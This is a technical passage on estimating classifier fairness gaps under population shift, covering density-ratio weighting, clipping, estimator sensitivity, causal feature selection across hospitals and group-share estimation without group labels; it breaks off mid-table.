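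These calculations all treat the weights as known, but the analyst has to estimate them from the same scarce records. If chance had put 7 self-employed applicants in the old data, the estimated weight would be 57, and with 13 it would be 31. In this simple case the errors partly cancel, because the self-employed records add up to 40% of the total weight either way. That isn't guaranteed when a model estimates the weights from many features. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the existing work requires the ratio either to have an upper limit or to be known exactly. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026), which analyses how errors in the estimated ratio affect weighted regression, describes ratio estimation as comparatively underexplored when the distribution of a continuous outcome changes.

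One practical response is to resample the data and repeat the whole calculation, refitting the weights each time, so that the interval for the fairness gap includes the error in the weights. But resampling cannot add cases that are missing from the data. If both self-employed repayers in group b were accepted, no resample will contain one who was rejected.

### Capping large weights

The usual remedy for huge weights is clipping, which replaces every weight above some limit with the limit itself. This makes the estimate steadier but moves it away from the deployment population. Suppose the classifier accepts 2 of the 10 self-employed applicants and 693 of the other 990, or 20% and 70%, and that these are also the true rates. The acceptance rate in deployment is then 0.4 · 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.50. (The lender could observe this rate directly, but the arithmetic is the same for a true positive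 rate, which it could not.)

| Limit on weights | Share of total weight on the 10 records | Effective sample size | Estimated rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 61 | 0.50 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 25% | 147 | 0.575 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 14% | 359 | 0.629 | 0.022 |

Clipping the weights at 10 cuts the standard error by more than half but adds a bias of 0.13, so the clipped estimate is worse overall. Its interval would also be narrow and centered on the wrong value. If the classifier had accepted 60% of the self-employed, the bias would have been under 0.03 and clipping would have helped. An analyst who clips in effect assumes that the classifier treats the rare kind of applicant much like everyone else. That is an uncomfortable assumption for a fairness check, particularly when the rare kind is concentrated in one group. The bias in the gap is the difference between the biases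 in the two groups' rates, so it cancels if clipping affects both rates equally and remains in full if clipping affects only one.

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, propose a smoother cap. They compare the new population with a blend of the new and the old. In terms of the ordinary weight w, their relative ratio is

w_α = w / (α·w + 1 − α)

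with α at least 0 and below 1. At α = 0 this is the ordinary ratio. For any larger α it stays below 1/α, however large w becomes, and as α approaches 1 every weight approaches 1. The least-squares method extends to it with only a small change in the equations. Yamada and colleagues show that the error in comparing two populations this way depends on the largest value of the ratio, so a capped ratio is easier to estimate well.

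But old records weighted by the relative ratio w_α represent a compromise between the two populations rather than the new population alone. In the example, α = 0.1 reduces the weight of 40 to 8.2, and the 10 self-employed applicants then carry 12% of the total weight. With α = 0.5 they carry 2.5%, not much more than the 1% they would carry without weighting. These values of α may work for detecting that two populations differ, which is the method's purpose, and still be far too large for estimating a rate in one of them.

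The penalty in uLSIF can have the same effect without the analyst noticing. If each kind of applicant has one weight, that weight is the kind's new share divided by the sum of its old share and the penalty strength. A penalty of 0.01 leaves the weight of the 990 records almost unchanged, at 0.60, but halves the weight of the other 10, from 40 to 0.4/(0.01 + 0.01) = 20. Two analysts who both report uLSIF weights may therefore have reduced the largest ones by quite different amounts. Doubly robust estimation, which combines the weights with predicted outcomes, is another way to rely less on extreme weights.

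### How much the choice of estimator matters

An analyst could pick whichever ratio estimator was convenient if they all gave nearly the same fairness figures. The most detailed evidence on whether they do comes from the related problem of measuring fairness when predictions are numbers, such as insurance prices or loan sizes. Acceptance and error rates have no direct equivalent there, because hardly any two people have exactly the same outcome or prediction.

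Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, get around this by comparing whole distributions. Call the two groups 0 and 1. For independence, the measure is based on the ratio

r_ind = p(Ŷ | A = 1) / p(Ŷ | A = 0)

and for separation on the same ratio among people with the same outcome:

r_sep = p(Ŷ | Y, A = 1) / p(Ŷ | Y, A = 0)

The ratios r_ind and r_sep equal 1 everywhere if independence and separation hold, respectively. To estimate r_ind, an analyst trains a classifier to predict a person's group from the predictor's output, converts its probabilities to odds and corrects for group sizes. For r_sep, the analyst trains one classifier to predict the group from both the output and the outcome, trains another to predict it from the outcome alone, and divides the first one's odds by the second's. The reported measure is the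 average ratio over all records. In a simulation with 1,000 records, the measure for a fair predictor was 1.03 for independence and 1.02 for separation. For a predictor whose average output depended on the group, it was 4.49 and 9.71.

These ratios compare two groups within one population, not old records with new ones. Studies of them show how sensitive a ratio-based fairness measure is to the method of estimating the ratio, but they do not test whether reweighting corrects for a population shift. Reweighting is likely to have the same weaknesses, however, because its steps are so similar. Steinberg and colleagues warn that a single record with a tiny probability in the denominator can dominate the average, and they offer a second measure, based on mutual information, that stays between 0 and 1.

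Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, tested whether the choice of estimator changes which models look fairest. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets: about 20,000 law students' grades, crime levels in about 2,000 communities and insurance costs for about 1,300 people. They scored every model's fairness with several ratio estimators and compared the resulting rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The table compares rankings from other estimators with those from plain logistic regression. Lasso is logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and the two kernel versions allow curved relationships.

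| Measure | Estimator | Law school | Communities | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Lasso | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Independence | Gaussian kernel | 0.84 | 0.11 | −0.49 |
| Independence | Polynomial kernel | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.13 |
| Independence | LSIF | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Separation | Lasso | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Separation | Gaussian kernel | 0.89 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| Separation | Polynomial kernel | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
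| Separation | LSIF | 0.82 | not available | 0.40 |

The agreement between logistic regression and lasso is weak evidence that either is right. Almajed and colleagues explain that these classifiers have only one or two inputs, so the penalty hardly changes the fit and the two are nearly the same estimator. Rankings from estimators that do differ often had little in common, and some were reversed. On the insurance data, the Gaussian and polynomial versions had a correlation of −0.67 for independence and −0.59 for separation, so the models that looked fairest by one tended to look least fair by the other. With only 22 models, correlations between about −0.4 and 0.4 are compatible with no relationship, but the strong negative ones are harder to attribute to chance.

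Almajed and colleagues ran uLSIF with a parameter α of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and found low and erratic correlations with other estimators, especially at 1. If this is the α of the relative ratio, the true ratio at α = 1 is 1 for every record and every model, so a ranking based on it would contain only estimation noise. The results at 0.25 are more informative. For independence, their correlation with logistic regression was 0.63 on the law school data, 0.17 on communities and −0.12 on insurance.

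Part of the instability comes from probabilities close to 1. When a classifier's probability rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, the odds rise from 999 to 9,999. For one model on the communities data, logistic regression gave 112 records a probability above 0.999, and the independence score was 79.78. Capping the probabilities at 0.999 reduced the score to 46.17, capping at 0.99 to 8.19, and capping at 0.9 to 0.94. The true score cannot be below 1, because with exact probabilities the ratio averages 1 over group 0's records, as any density ratio does over its baseline population, and at least 1 over group 1's. The cap at 0.9 therefore added enough bias to produce an impossible score, and it may have hidden severe unfairness.

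Almajed and colleagues also created 40 artificial datasets of 1,000 records in which the groups' average values moved steadily apart. While the groups overlapped heavily, logistic regression and the polynomial version ranked the datasets almost identically for independence, with a correlation of 0.94. When the groups were three to four standard deviations apart, that correlation was −0.12. The true values were known, and at this separation logistic regression still had a correlation of 0.96 with them, while the polynomial version's fell to −0.21. But the test favours logistic regression. The data came from two normal distributions with equal spread, so the logarithm of the ratio is exactly the straight line that logistic regression fits, which isn't guaranteed with real data.

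Capping probabilities at 0.99 raised the correlation between those two estimators from −0.12 to 0.98 on the artificial data. On the real datasets the effect was mixed. For the two kernel versions measuring independence, capping left the correlation unchanged on two datasets and lowered it from 0.10 to −0.21 on the third. Agreement after capping is also weak evidence of accuracy, since estimators that hit the same cap on the same records will agree even if they are wrong.

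Unlike these scores, a reweighted true positive rate always stays between 0 and 1, but one record with an extreme ratio can still determine the rate. It is sensible to compute the fairness gap with at least two different kinds of density-ratio estimator, such as logistic regression and uLSIF. A large difference between the results is a reason to distrust both, but they can also be wrong when they agree closely.

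### Weighting compared with other methods

Two earlier studies compared importance weighting with alternatives under covariate shift. Both used the weights to train classifiers, then measured the classifiers' fairness using deployment outcomes withheld during training. They show how weights behave on real records, but neither checked a reweighted estimate of a fairness gap against the true gap.

Rezaei and colleagues used four datasets: criminal reoffending (6,167 people), German credit (1,000), drug use (1,885) and irregular heartbeat (452 people with 279 features). They made the populations differ by sampling along the first principal component, the combination of features that varies most. Three strengths of shift per dataset gave 12 settings, and they repeated each one ten times. Their own method trains a classifier against the worst outcomes consistent with the old records. It inverts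 the density ratio to p_S / p_T, so a person unlike anyone in the old data gets a ratio near zero, which reduces the features' influence on the prediction. Importance weighting instead gives the most weight to the few old records that resemble such a person.

The new method had the smallest average gap in true positive rates in 10 of the 12 settings, and in four of those it also matched or beat the best competitor on prediction error. The competitors included logistic regression with importance weights, both with and without a fairness constraint. On the German credit data, the gap widened with the shift for every competitor but one, so weighting the training data did not prevent it.

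However, the comparison was not especially favourable to weighting. Rezaei and colleagues estimated the two densities separately, from only the first two principal components, and divided them after adding a small constant to each to prevent extreme values. This approach did worst in Kanamori and colleagues' simulations as the number of features grew, although it is workable in two dimensions. The new method also depended on these ratios. On the drug data with milder shifts, its results varied considerably with the accuracy of the ratios and were much better with two components than with one.

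Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, tested weights from KLIEP and LSIF, which avoid separate density estimates. Using only 50 unlabelled records from the new population, they ran each method 50 times on four datasets, including the drug and heartbeat data that Rezaei and colleagues had used. Their alternative trains on the old records without weights, pushes the classifier towards confident predictions on new records that are unlike the old ones, and encourages it to represent the two groups similarly.

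On the Adult income data, a neural network trained without accounting for shift or fairness misclassified 17.7% of the new records. The error rate was 20.8% with KLIEP weights, 19.4% with LSIF weights and 14.8% with the new method. The accuracy gap between groups was 5.8 percentage points for the plain network, 4.4 with KLIEP, 6.7 with LSIF and 3.0 with the new method. On the drug data, the variance of the error rate across runs was up to 20–40 times higher with weights than with the new method, and the variance of the equalised odds gap was up to 10–12 times higher.

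Havaldar and colleagues also studied what they call asymmetric covariate shift, in which only one group's features change, as in the lending example. When they shifted group 1 of the drug data, the equalised odds gap was 10 times smaller with the new method than with one of the two weighting methods and 5 times smaller than with the other. When they shifted group 0, the new method cut the gap by up to about half on the Adult and heartbeat data, with a similar error rate. Ratios like these can make small differences look large. With both groups shifted, the new method's average gap on the drug data was 0.002, so even a modest gap would be many times larger.

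Two conditions in the experiment made it hard for weighting to work. First, there were only fifty new records from which to learn a ratio over 97 features in the Adult data, or 279 in the heartbeat data. A lender with thousands of new applicants could estimate the ratio more accurately. Second, the weights came from the features alone, without group membership. When only one group shifts, such pooled weights are wrong for both groups, as they were in the lending example, so some of the apparent instability in the asymmetric tests may be error that more data would not remove. Still, the theoretical argument of Havaldar and colleagues doesn't depend on either condition, because their bound on the error of weighted training grows with the largest weight and the variance of the weights even when the weights are known exactly.

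More recent work asks how much of the correction to apply. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, consider the simple case in which only the sizes of the groups change. If a minority is 10% of the training data and 30% of the deployment population, full weighting trains the model as if the share were 30%. They derive a bound on the model's expected error that is lowest at a compromise,

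(1 − γ) · deployment share + γ · training share

with γ between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.2 the minority would count for 26%. The best γ is larger when the minority has few records or when the groups are similar, and it shrinks to zero as the data grow. In experiments on the Adult and reoffending data, this partial correction matched or beat the alternatives, including full weighting.

This supports the general point that weights that are right on average can be too noisy to use in full, but it does not carry over directly to measuring separation. A change in group sizes alone does not change the separation gap, so correcting fully, partially or not at all gives the same answer. The choice matters only when the mix of features changes within a group. In that case, shrinking the weights towards 1 has the same drawback as clipping, because it moves the estimate back towards the gap in the old population.

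## Medical prediction across sites: which features to use

The weights in the earlier examples used every recorded feature. If a feature means something different in the new population, the chance of the outcome given that feature changes, and the covariate shift assumption fails. Leaving the feature out can make the assumption hold again. Singh and colleagues use causal graphs to decide which features a medical classifier should keep to be both accurate and fair at a new site.

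### A flu classifier

In the main example, a model predicts whether a person has flu from age group (adult or child), risk of exposure to the virus and body temperature. The aim is equal error rates for adults and children. Sites differ in their mix of ages. They also differ in how well they measure temperature, because clinicians take it at some sites while patients report their own at others.

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here, age group and exposure risk both point to flu, and flu points to temperature. Age group also points to temperature, because flu affects the temperature of children and adults differently. Another node represents the site and points to the two variables that differ between sites, age group and temperature.

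A set of features is stable if, once you know them, the site gives no further information about who has flu. Two routes connect the site to flu, and one of them runs through age group. Knowing the age group blocks this route, because the site affects how many children there are but not how often a child with a given exposure risk has flu. On the other route, arrows from the site and from flu meet at temperature, so the route stays closed unless the classifier uses temperature. The sets {age group} and {age group, exposure risk} are therefore stable. Exposure risk alone is not stable, because it leaves the route through age group open. Any set that includes temperature is also unstable, because it opens the other route.

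For example, suppose half of the adults with high exposure have flu at both sites. At one site, clinicians record a fever in 90% of those with flu and 10% of those without, so 90% of the adults with a recorded fever have flu. At the other, 70% of those with flu and 30% of those without self-report a fever, so only 70% of the adults with a reported fever have flu. The chance of flu given high exposure is the same at both sites, but it differs once temperature is added.

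### The two assumptions and the proof

Let V be the chosen features. Singh and colleagues first assume that V is stable, so that the chance of the outcome given V is the same in both populations:

p_T(y | v) = p_S(y | v)

Their second assumption depends on the fairness measure:

- for independence, p_T(v | a) = p_S(v | a)
- for separation, p_T(v | y, a) = p_S(v | y, a)

Equal true positive rates alone require the separation condition only for y = 1, and equal false positive rates only for y = 0.

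The proof treats error and fairness differently. For a classifier that uses only V, the error rate in deployment is

P_T(Ŷ ≠ Y) = Σ p_T(v) · P_T(Ŷ ≠ Y | v)

= Σ p_T(v) · P_S(Ŷ ≠ Y | v)

= E_S[w(V) · 1(Ŷ ≠ Y)], with w(v) = p_T(v) / p_S(v)

The second line uses the stability of V, and the third applies the importance-weighting identity. The density ratio covers only the chosen features, so temperature does not affect the weights.

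The fairness constraint needs no weights. Among people in group a with outcome y, the rate of positive decisions is

P_T(Ŷ = 1 | y, a) = Σ p_T(v | y, a) · P(Ŷ = 1 | v)

= Σ p_S(v | y, a) · P(Ŷ = 1 | v)

= P_S(Ŷ = 1 | y, a)

The true and false positive rates are therefore the same at both sites, and so are the gaps between groups. The same argument, without conditioning on y, applies to independence.

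Two kinds of shift fit these assumptions. In one, the site affects the outcome only through group membership, as when the share of women among loan applicants changes. In the other, the site affects something that the outcome also affects, such as temperature, and the classifier can leave that feature out. The method does not cover a site that changes some other cause of the outcome, or one that changes the outcome directly, for example by diagnosing the disease differently.

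If no records from the new site are available to compute the weights, Singh and colleagues train a classifier on the old records with V and the fairness constraint. They prove that this classifier has the lowest worst-case error of any fair classifier over all the populations that satisfy the assumptions. The proof covers independence, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, but not full separation.

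### When only the first assumption holds

If V includes group membership, the two assumptions for separation amount to assuming both covariate shift and group-specific prevalence shift. By Bayes' rule, as shown earlier, unless the features predict the outcome with certainty, both can hold within a group only if nothing in that group has changed, so the sites can differ only in the sizes of their groups.

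Measuring the separation gap requires less than this. If V is stable, includes the group, and contains every feature the classifier uses, then the weighted true and false positive rates from the lending example are correct with w(v) as the weight. The lending example violates the second assumption, because the share of group b's repayers with high scores fell from 80% to 50%. The feature-selection method would find nothing usable there, but reweighting gave the right gap of 0.3. The second assumption is useful mainly when there are no new records for estimating weights.

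Neither approach helps with a classifier that already uses temperature. Its true positive rate at the new site depends on the temperatures recorded there for people with flu, and without outcome data nobody knows who has flu.

### Results on simulated and kidney data

Singh and colleagues simulated the flu example with 50 pairs of training and deployment datasets, each containing 2,000 records. As they strengthened the shift, temperatures became noisier and the disadvantaged age group grew from about 50% to 94% of the population. A logistic regression that used all the features lost accuracy. Adapting the classifier for accuracy alone, by using only age group and exposure risk, kept it accurate but made it less fair, as measured by its violation of separation.

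A likely reason is that noisy temperatures make decisions more random in both groups, which lowers accuracy but also narrows the gap between them. Without temperature, age group has more influence on each decision. Using the stable features with a fairness constraint kept unfairness low and reduced accuracy only slightly when the shift was large. When the shift was small, leaving out temperature discarded useful information.

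In the healthcare case study, Singh and colleagues predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using 24,852 admissions at one US hospital, about 21% of which involved such an injury. They split the records at random into training and deployment sets. To make the sets differ, they removed half of the women from the training set, which cut their share from 40% to 25%, and deleted half of the deployment set's values for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that helps predict kidney injury. Their graph implies that the classifier should not use this test.

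The table gives medians over 50 runs. The fairness violation is the largest difference between one sex's error rate and the overall error rate among people with the same outcome. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model identifies the less common outcome, and higher is better.

| Features | Fairness constraint | Fairness violation | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 0.0404 | 0.626 |
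| Without the blood test | No | 0.0370 | 0.651 |
| All | Yes | 0.0193 | 0.620 |
| Without the blood test | Yes | 0.0193 | 0.645 |

Unlike in the simulation, adapting for accuracy alone did not increase unfairness here. With the stable features, the constraint cut the violation by almost half and lowered AUPRC by 0.8%. The constraint reduced the violation to the same level when the classifier kept the blood test, so choosing stable features improved accuracy but not fairness.

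The study is limited evidence for using the method at a real second hospital, because all the records came from one hospital and the researchers introduced exactly the shifts that their graph described. They also filled in missing test results with the average, which they acknowledge makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from the effect of handling missing data. The study also does not test the reweighting part of the proof, because they trained every model in the table on the unweighted training set.

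### Sites that differ in several ways at once

The method needs a correct graph, and it may not help if sites differ in many ways. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues found such differences in both applications they studied in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022).

The first application was a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. It was trained on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states and tested on 1,843 cases from Colombia. A prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between adult age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the US data and 12.86 points on the Colombian data. For patients aged 65 and over, accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

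Schrouff and colleagues then tested which parts of the data had changed. The Colombian patients were older. Three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency even after adjusting for age and sex, and the photographs differed even among patients with the same condition, age and sex. In a second comparison, with skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, 25 of the 27 categories differed in frequency. Dropping an affected feature, as in the flu example, is not practical with photographs because a single pixel has no clinical meaning.

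The second application predicted whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. The training data came from 17,641 patients in general, surgical and trauma units, and the deployment data from 10,442 patients in two heart units of the same hospital. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both datasets, so comparing only its size would not have shown that it affected different age groups. Predictions for patients aged 45–64 were less accurate than average in the general units and more accurate than average in the heart units.

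Patients' age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments all differed between the two kinds of unit. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that the rule of Singh and colleagues would leave no usable features. They suspect that these differences share a cause, the reason for admission, which was not available to the model. Equalising error rates across age groups in the general units made the model less fair in the heart units, where the separation gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16.

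Schrouff and colleagues also apply the rule to simplified graphs. In these graphs, clinical features remain usable if only the mix of groups differs between sites. If the features or the outcome also depend directly on the site, either group membership is the only usable feature or no feature is usable.

Three of the four researchers behind the flu example later studied a much larger set of hospitals in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and colleagues, 2022), using 70,126 intensive-care stays at 179 US hospitals. They trained models to predict death at each of the ten largest hospitals and applied them to the others. Among patients who died, the false negative rate is the share the model had classed as low-risk. The median gap in this rate between Black, Hispanic and Asian patients as one group and all other patients was about 0.09, and the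 middle half of the gaps ranged from 0.046 to 0.168. Some models missed a larger share of deaths in the minority group, and others in the majority.

Part of this variation must be noise. One hospital had only 74 minority patients, which means four or five deaths at a death rate of 6%. Pooling hospitals by region increased the sample sizes and reduced the median gap to 0.04. It also averaged out differences between hospitals, so the reduction does not show how much of the original gap was noise.

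The study did not test the feature-selection method, but its results suggest that the method's conditions would be hard to meet. The recorded data differed significantly between every pair of hospitals. According to an algorithm that infers causal graphs from data, the hospital directly affected age, race, three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory measurements. These differences also complicate the tests that Ulichney and Coston ran on the same database. They chose three hospitals whose patients differed from the average in age, race or ethnicity, but those hospitals are likely to differ in other ways too.

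Models trained on chest X-rays show a similar pattern. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. For 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, they measured the correlation between the models' fairness gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere. It ranged from −0.50 or lower to 0.98, and was negative for five combinations and weakly positive for three. Overall accuracy in Boston, by contrast, consistently correlated with accuracy elsewhere.

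In one example from Yang and colleagues, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly classed ill women and ill men as healthy at about the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men. They also found statistically significant differences between sites in disease rates and in the images, both overall and within groups. With hundreds of thousands of images, even small differences are significant, so these tests show that several things changed but not how much each mattered.

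Sites can also differ in how patients enter the records. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible model for each group carries over to the full population if selection into the data depends only on features or group membership. This guarantee fails if selection depends on the outcome together with either of them. A hospital could easily have this problem if it admits patients partly for their age and partly for signs of the disease that the records omit.

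### What new records can test without outcomes

Singh and colleagues state that an analyst without outcomes from the new site can test only one of their assumptions, the one for independence. The test compares the distribution of V within each group at the two sites.

The same comparison can reveal problems with separation. If V includes the group, the two assumptions imply that the distribution of features within each group is the same at both sites, unless the features predict the outcome with certainty. If exposure risk is distributed differently among adults at the new site, at least one assumption is false. The analyst can still reweight if there is good reason to think that V is stable.

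However, matching features do not confirm the assumptions. The chance of flu given the features can change without any visible effect on the unlabelled records, like the fall in repayment in the lending example. This could happen if many adults at the new site have had an unrecorded vaccination.

The causal graph also affects how much researchers can test with unlabelled records. In the intensive-care example, Schrouff and colleagues could check patients' age and sex, illnesses, treatments and laboratory results without knowing how long anyone stayed. They needed outcomes only to check whether similar patients were still equally likely to have long stays. In the skin example, the disease causes how the photograph looks, so they needed diagnoses to test both the disease rates and how each disease looked in the photographs.

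Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some data early from the places where a model is likely to be used. For each variable, their test reweights both sets of records so that the variable's causes have the same distribution, then compares the variable's average in the two sets. When they compared the US skin data with itself, the test gave false alarms 2–8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. But the test can miss changes that don't affect the average, and it can miss changes of any kind when samples are small. They therefore advise using it to find possible problems, not to prove that a feature is stable.

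## Independence when deployment records omit group membership

Independence is normally easy to measure because it compares only decisions, which the lender already knows. It becomes hard to measure if the new records omit group membership. In the lending example, the lender would know that it had accepted 700 of 2,000 new applicants, but not which group each applicant belonged to.

Records often omit group membership. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) points out that the law forbids companies in some fields to collect data such as race, and that privacy standards and fear of bad publicity discourage companies in other fields from collecting it. The US tax agency does not record taxpayers' race (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024, *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*).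 To compare audit rates by race, researchers had to estimate race from surnames and addresses, and they matched some taxpayers to voter registration records that include it.

### Reweighting by features alone

The acceptance rate of group a in deployment is

AR(a) = E_T[Ŷ · 1(A = a)] / E_T[1(A = a)]

Both averages involve the group, so the lender cannot compute them from the new records. The importance-weighting identity turns them into weighted averages over old records that include the group, with the weight

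w(x, a) = [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] · [p_T(a | x) / p_S(a | x)]

The lender can estimate the first factor from features alone. The second factor depends on the missing labels, so the lender has to assume that it equals 1, meaning that group membership given features has not changed. The estimator is then

AR(a) ≈ Σ w·Ŷ / Σ w, with both sums over all old records in group a and w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

The formula does not use outcomes, so a survey that recorded only features and group would do as the old data.

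The assumption holds if the population changes only through selection on recorded features. If a lender introduces a minimum income, for example, each group's share stays the same among applicants who meet the minimum and have the same recorded features. The assumption fails if the lender advertises in one group's newspapers, because that group's share then rises at every income. A change in group sizes alone can therefore bias this estimate, although it causes no bias when the records include group membership. Suppose the lender accepts everyone with a high score, which 80% of group a and 20% of group b have. If group b grows from half of all applicants to three quarters, the true acceptance rates stay at 0.80 and 0.20, but the estimates become 0.68 and 0.12.

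The lender can also work from the new records. It uses the old data to estimate g(x), the chance that a person with features x belongs to group a, and computes

AR(a) ≈ Σ g·Ŷ / Σ g, with both sums over all new records

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) derives both approaches for the general problem of estimating how common a class is, and suggests using one to check the other. A disagreement would reveal a badly fitted model, but the check would not confirm that the probability of group membership given the features is unchanged, because both approaches assume it.

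The features must also include everything the classifier uses. Estimates of race from surname and address leave out income, for instance. Elzayn and colleagues give the resulting error in large samples, even when the population has not changed:

estimated gap = true gap − E[Cov(Ŷ, A | g)] / Var(A)

A is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and g is the estimated chance that A = 1. The covariance is negative if, among people with the same g, the lender accepts members of group 1 less often. If the lender also accepts group 1 less often overall, the estimate will usually understate the gap. Elzayn and colleagues pair this estimate with one from a regression. Under conditions they can check on a small labelled sample, the regression estimate errs in the opposite direction, so the true gap lies between the two. They assume all the data come from one population, so the method does not handle a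 shift.

### An estimated gap of zero

In the lending example, weights based on the score alone are 0.7 for a high score and 1.3 for a low one, as calculated earlier. With these weights, the estimated acceptance rate is 0.35 for both groups, so the estimated gap is 0, but the true rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

The assumption failed because group b's share of applicants with high scores fell from 50% (500 of every 1,000) to about 29% (200 of 700), while its share of applicants with low scores rose from 50% to 62%. The lender could detect the error from each group's observed acceptance rate, but without group labels it knows only the overall rate, which is 35% in both the estimate and the new records.

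The estimate would have been zero for any new mix of scores. At each score level, the old applicants were split evenly between the groups, so the score gives no information about membership. If the groups had traded places, with group a's scores falling instead of group b's, the gap would have had the opposite sign, but the new records would have looked the same. A lender can hope to measure the gap only if its records contain something related to group membership, such as postcodes.

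### Training with group labels from one population

Coston and colleagues use feature weights to train models when only one of the two populations has group labels. If only the old records have group labels, they estimate the weights by logistic regression, then change them as little as possible until the weighted shares of positive outcomes in any two groups differ by no more than a chosen limit, while keeping each group's share of the total weight fixed. If only the new records have group labels, they instead measure the differences between the groups' average scores in those records and repeatedly adjust the training weights to reduce those differences.

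They tested both methods on two datasets. The first came from a 2015 US survey, with people earning less than the median of $21,000 as the old population and everyone else as the new one. The model predicted whether a person's annual health costs would exceed $1,272, and the groups were combinations of race and sex. The second dataset imitates the records of the mobile-money lender described earlier, with groups defined by sex and age. The table gives the largest gap between any two groups in the share of people scoring above the decision threshold, in percentage points. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

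| Training method | Health costs: gap | Health costs: AUC | Loans: gap | Loans: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.2 | 0.799 | 8.1 | 0.642 |
| Feature weights only | 21.1 | 0.786 | 7.2 | 0.639 |
| Group labels in old records | 14.3 | 0.788 | 3.3 | 0.630 |
| Group labels in new records | 3.4 | 0.708 | 4.4 | 0.639 |

Labels from either population helped train a fairer model, although the smallest gap for health costs came with a clear loss of accuracy. But Coston and colleagues calculated these gaps from the true group labels in deployment and did not compare them with a reweighted estimate. The health data give some reason for caution about such estimates, because the method that used old labels kept the groups' weighted outcome rates within 5 points of each other, yet the gap in deployment was 14.3 points. This is only weak evidence against the weights, since a model's acceptance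 rates can differ between groups even when outcome rates do not.

### Estimating group shares by adjusted counting

Quantification is the task of estimating how common a class is in a sample, rather than labelling each member correctly. Fabris and colleagues apply it to independence by estimating group b's share among the people a classifier accepted and among those it rejected. Together with the numbers accepted and rejected, these shares give each group's acceptance rate.

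One of the simplest methods is adjusted counting:

1. Split the old records that have group labels into people the lending classifier would accept and people it would reject.
2. For each part, train a second classifier to predict the group from the features. On records held out from training, measure t, the share of group b's members that it labels b, and f, the share of everyone else that it labels b.
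3. Apply it to the corresponding new records and find c, the share it labels b.
4. Estimate group b's true share s as (c − f) / (t − f).

The last step works because some of the people labelled b are labelled correctly and others by mistake, so c = t·s + f·(1 − s). Solving for s gives the correction.

Suppose the lender also records postcodes, and the group classifier labels 80% of group b and 20% of group a as b. These rates are the same for accepted and rejected applicants.

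| New applicants | Labelled b | c | Corrected share | Estimated members of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 accepted | 260 | 37.1% | 28.6% | 200 |
| 1,300 rejected | 740 | 56.9% | 61.5% | 800 |

Group b's estimated acceptance rate is 200/1,000 = 0.2 and group a's is 500/1,000 = 0.5, which are the true values. Without the correction, counting labels gives rates of 0.26 and 0.44, a gap of 0.18 instead of 0.3. Averaging probabilities does even worse here, with a gap of 0.11, because it counts each person labelled b as 0.8 of a member. In the old data, 80% of the people labelled b belonged to group b, but among the newly accepted applicants only 62% do, because group b is rarer there.

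Adjusted counting requires the group classifier's error rates to stay the same after the shift, both among accepted people and among rejected people. They do if the distribution of features among people with a given group and decision has not changed. If group b's new applicants came from more mixed neighbourhoods and t fell to 0.6, the estimated gap would be 0.225 instead of 0.3. The features must also distinguish the groups. With the credit score alone, t equals f and the correction divides by zero, so the lender can tell that it has no estimate.

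### Tests on income, reoffending and credit data

Fabris and colleagues tested these methods on the Adult income data (45,222 people, grouped by sex), the COMPAS reoffending data (5,278, by race) and Taiwanese credit card data (30,000, by sex). They trained a classifier without group labels, estimated its independence gap on separate records and compared the estimate with the true gap. In all they made over 700,000 estimates under five protocols:

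- changing the group shares among accepted or rejected people in deployment
- changing those shares in the old group-labelled records
- reducing the number of group-labelled records to as few as 1,000
- sampling the lending classifier's training data so that outcomes were linked to group membership
- changing outcome labels in that training data to create the same kind of link

The last three protocols kept the same population in the group-labelled and deployment records. The table gives the average error in the gap, in percentage points, for the first and third protocols. "Adjusted averaging" applies the correction to average probabilities instead of counts. SLD, named after its inventors, uses the old group shares to calculate each new person's probability of belonging to each group. It averages those probabilities to get new shares, then repeats the process until the shares stop changing.

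| Method | Changed shares: Adult | COMPAS | Credit card | Fewer records: Adult | COMPAS | Credit card |
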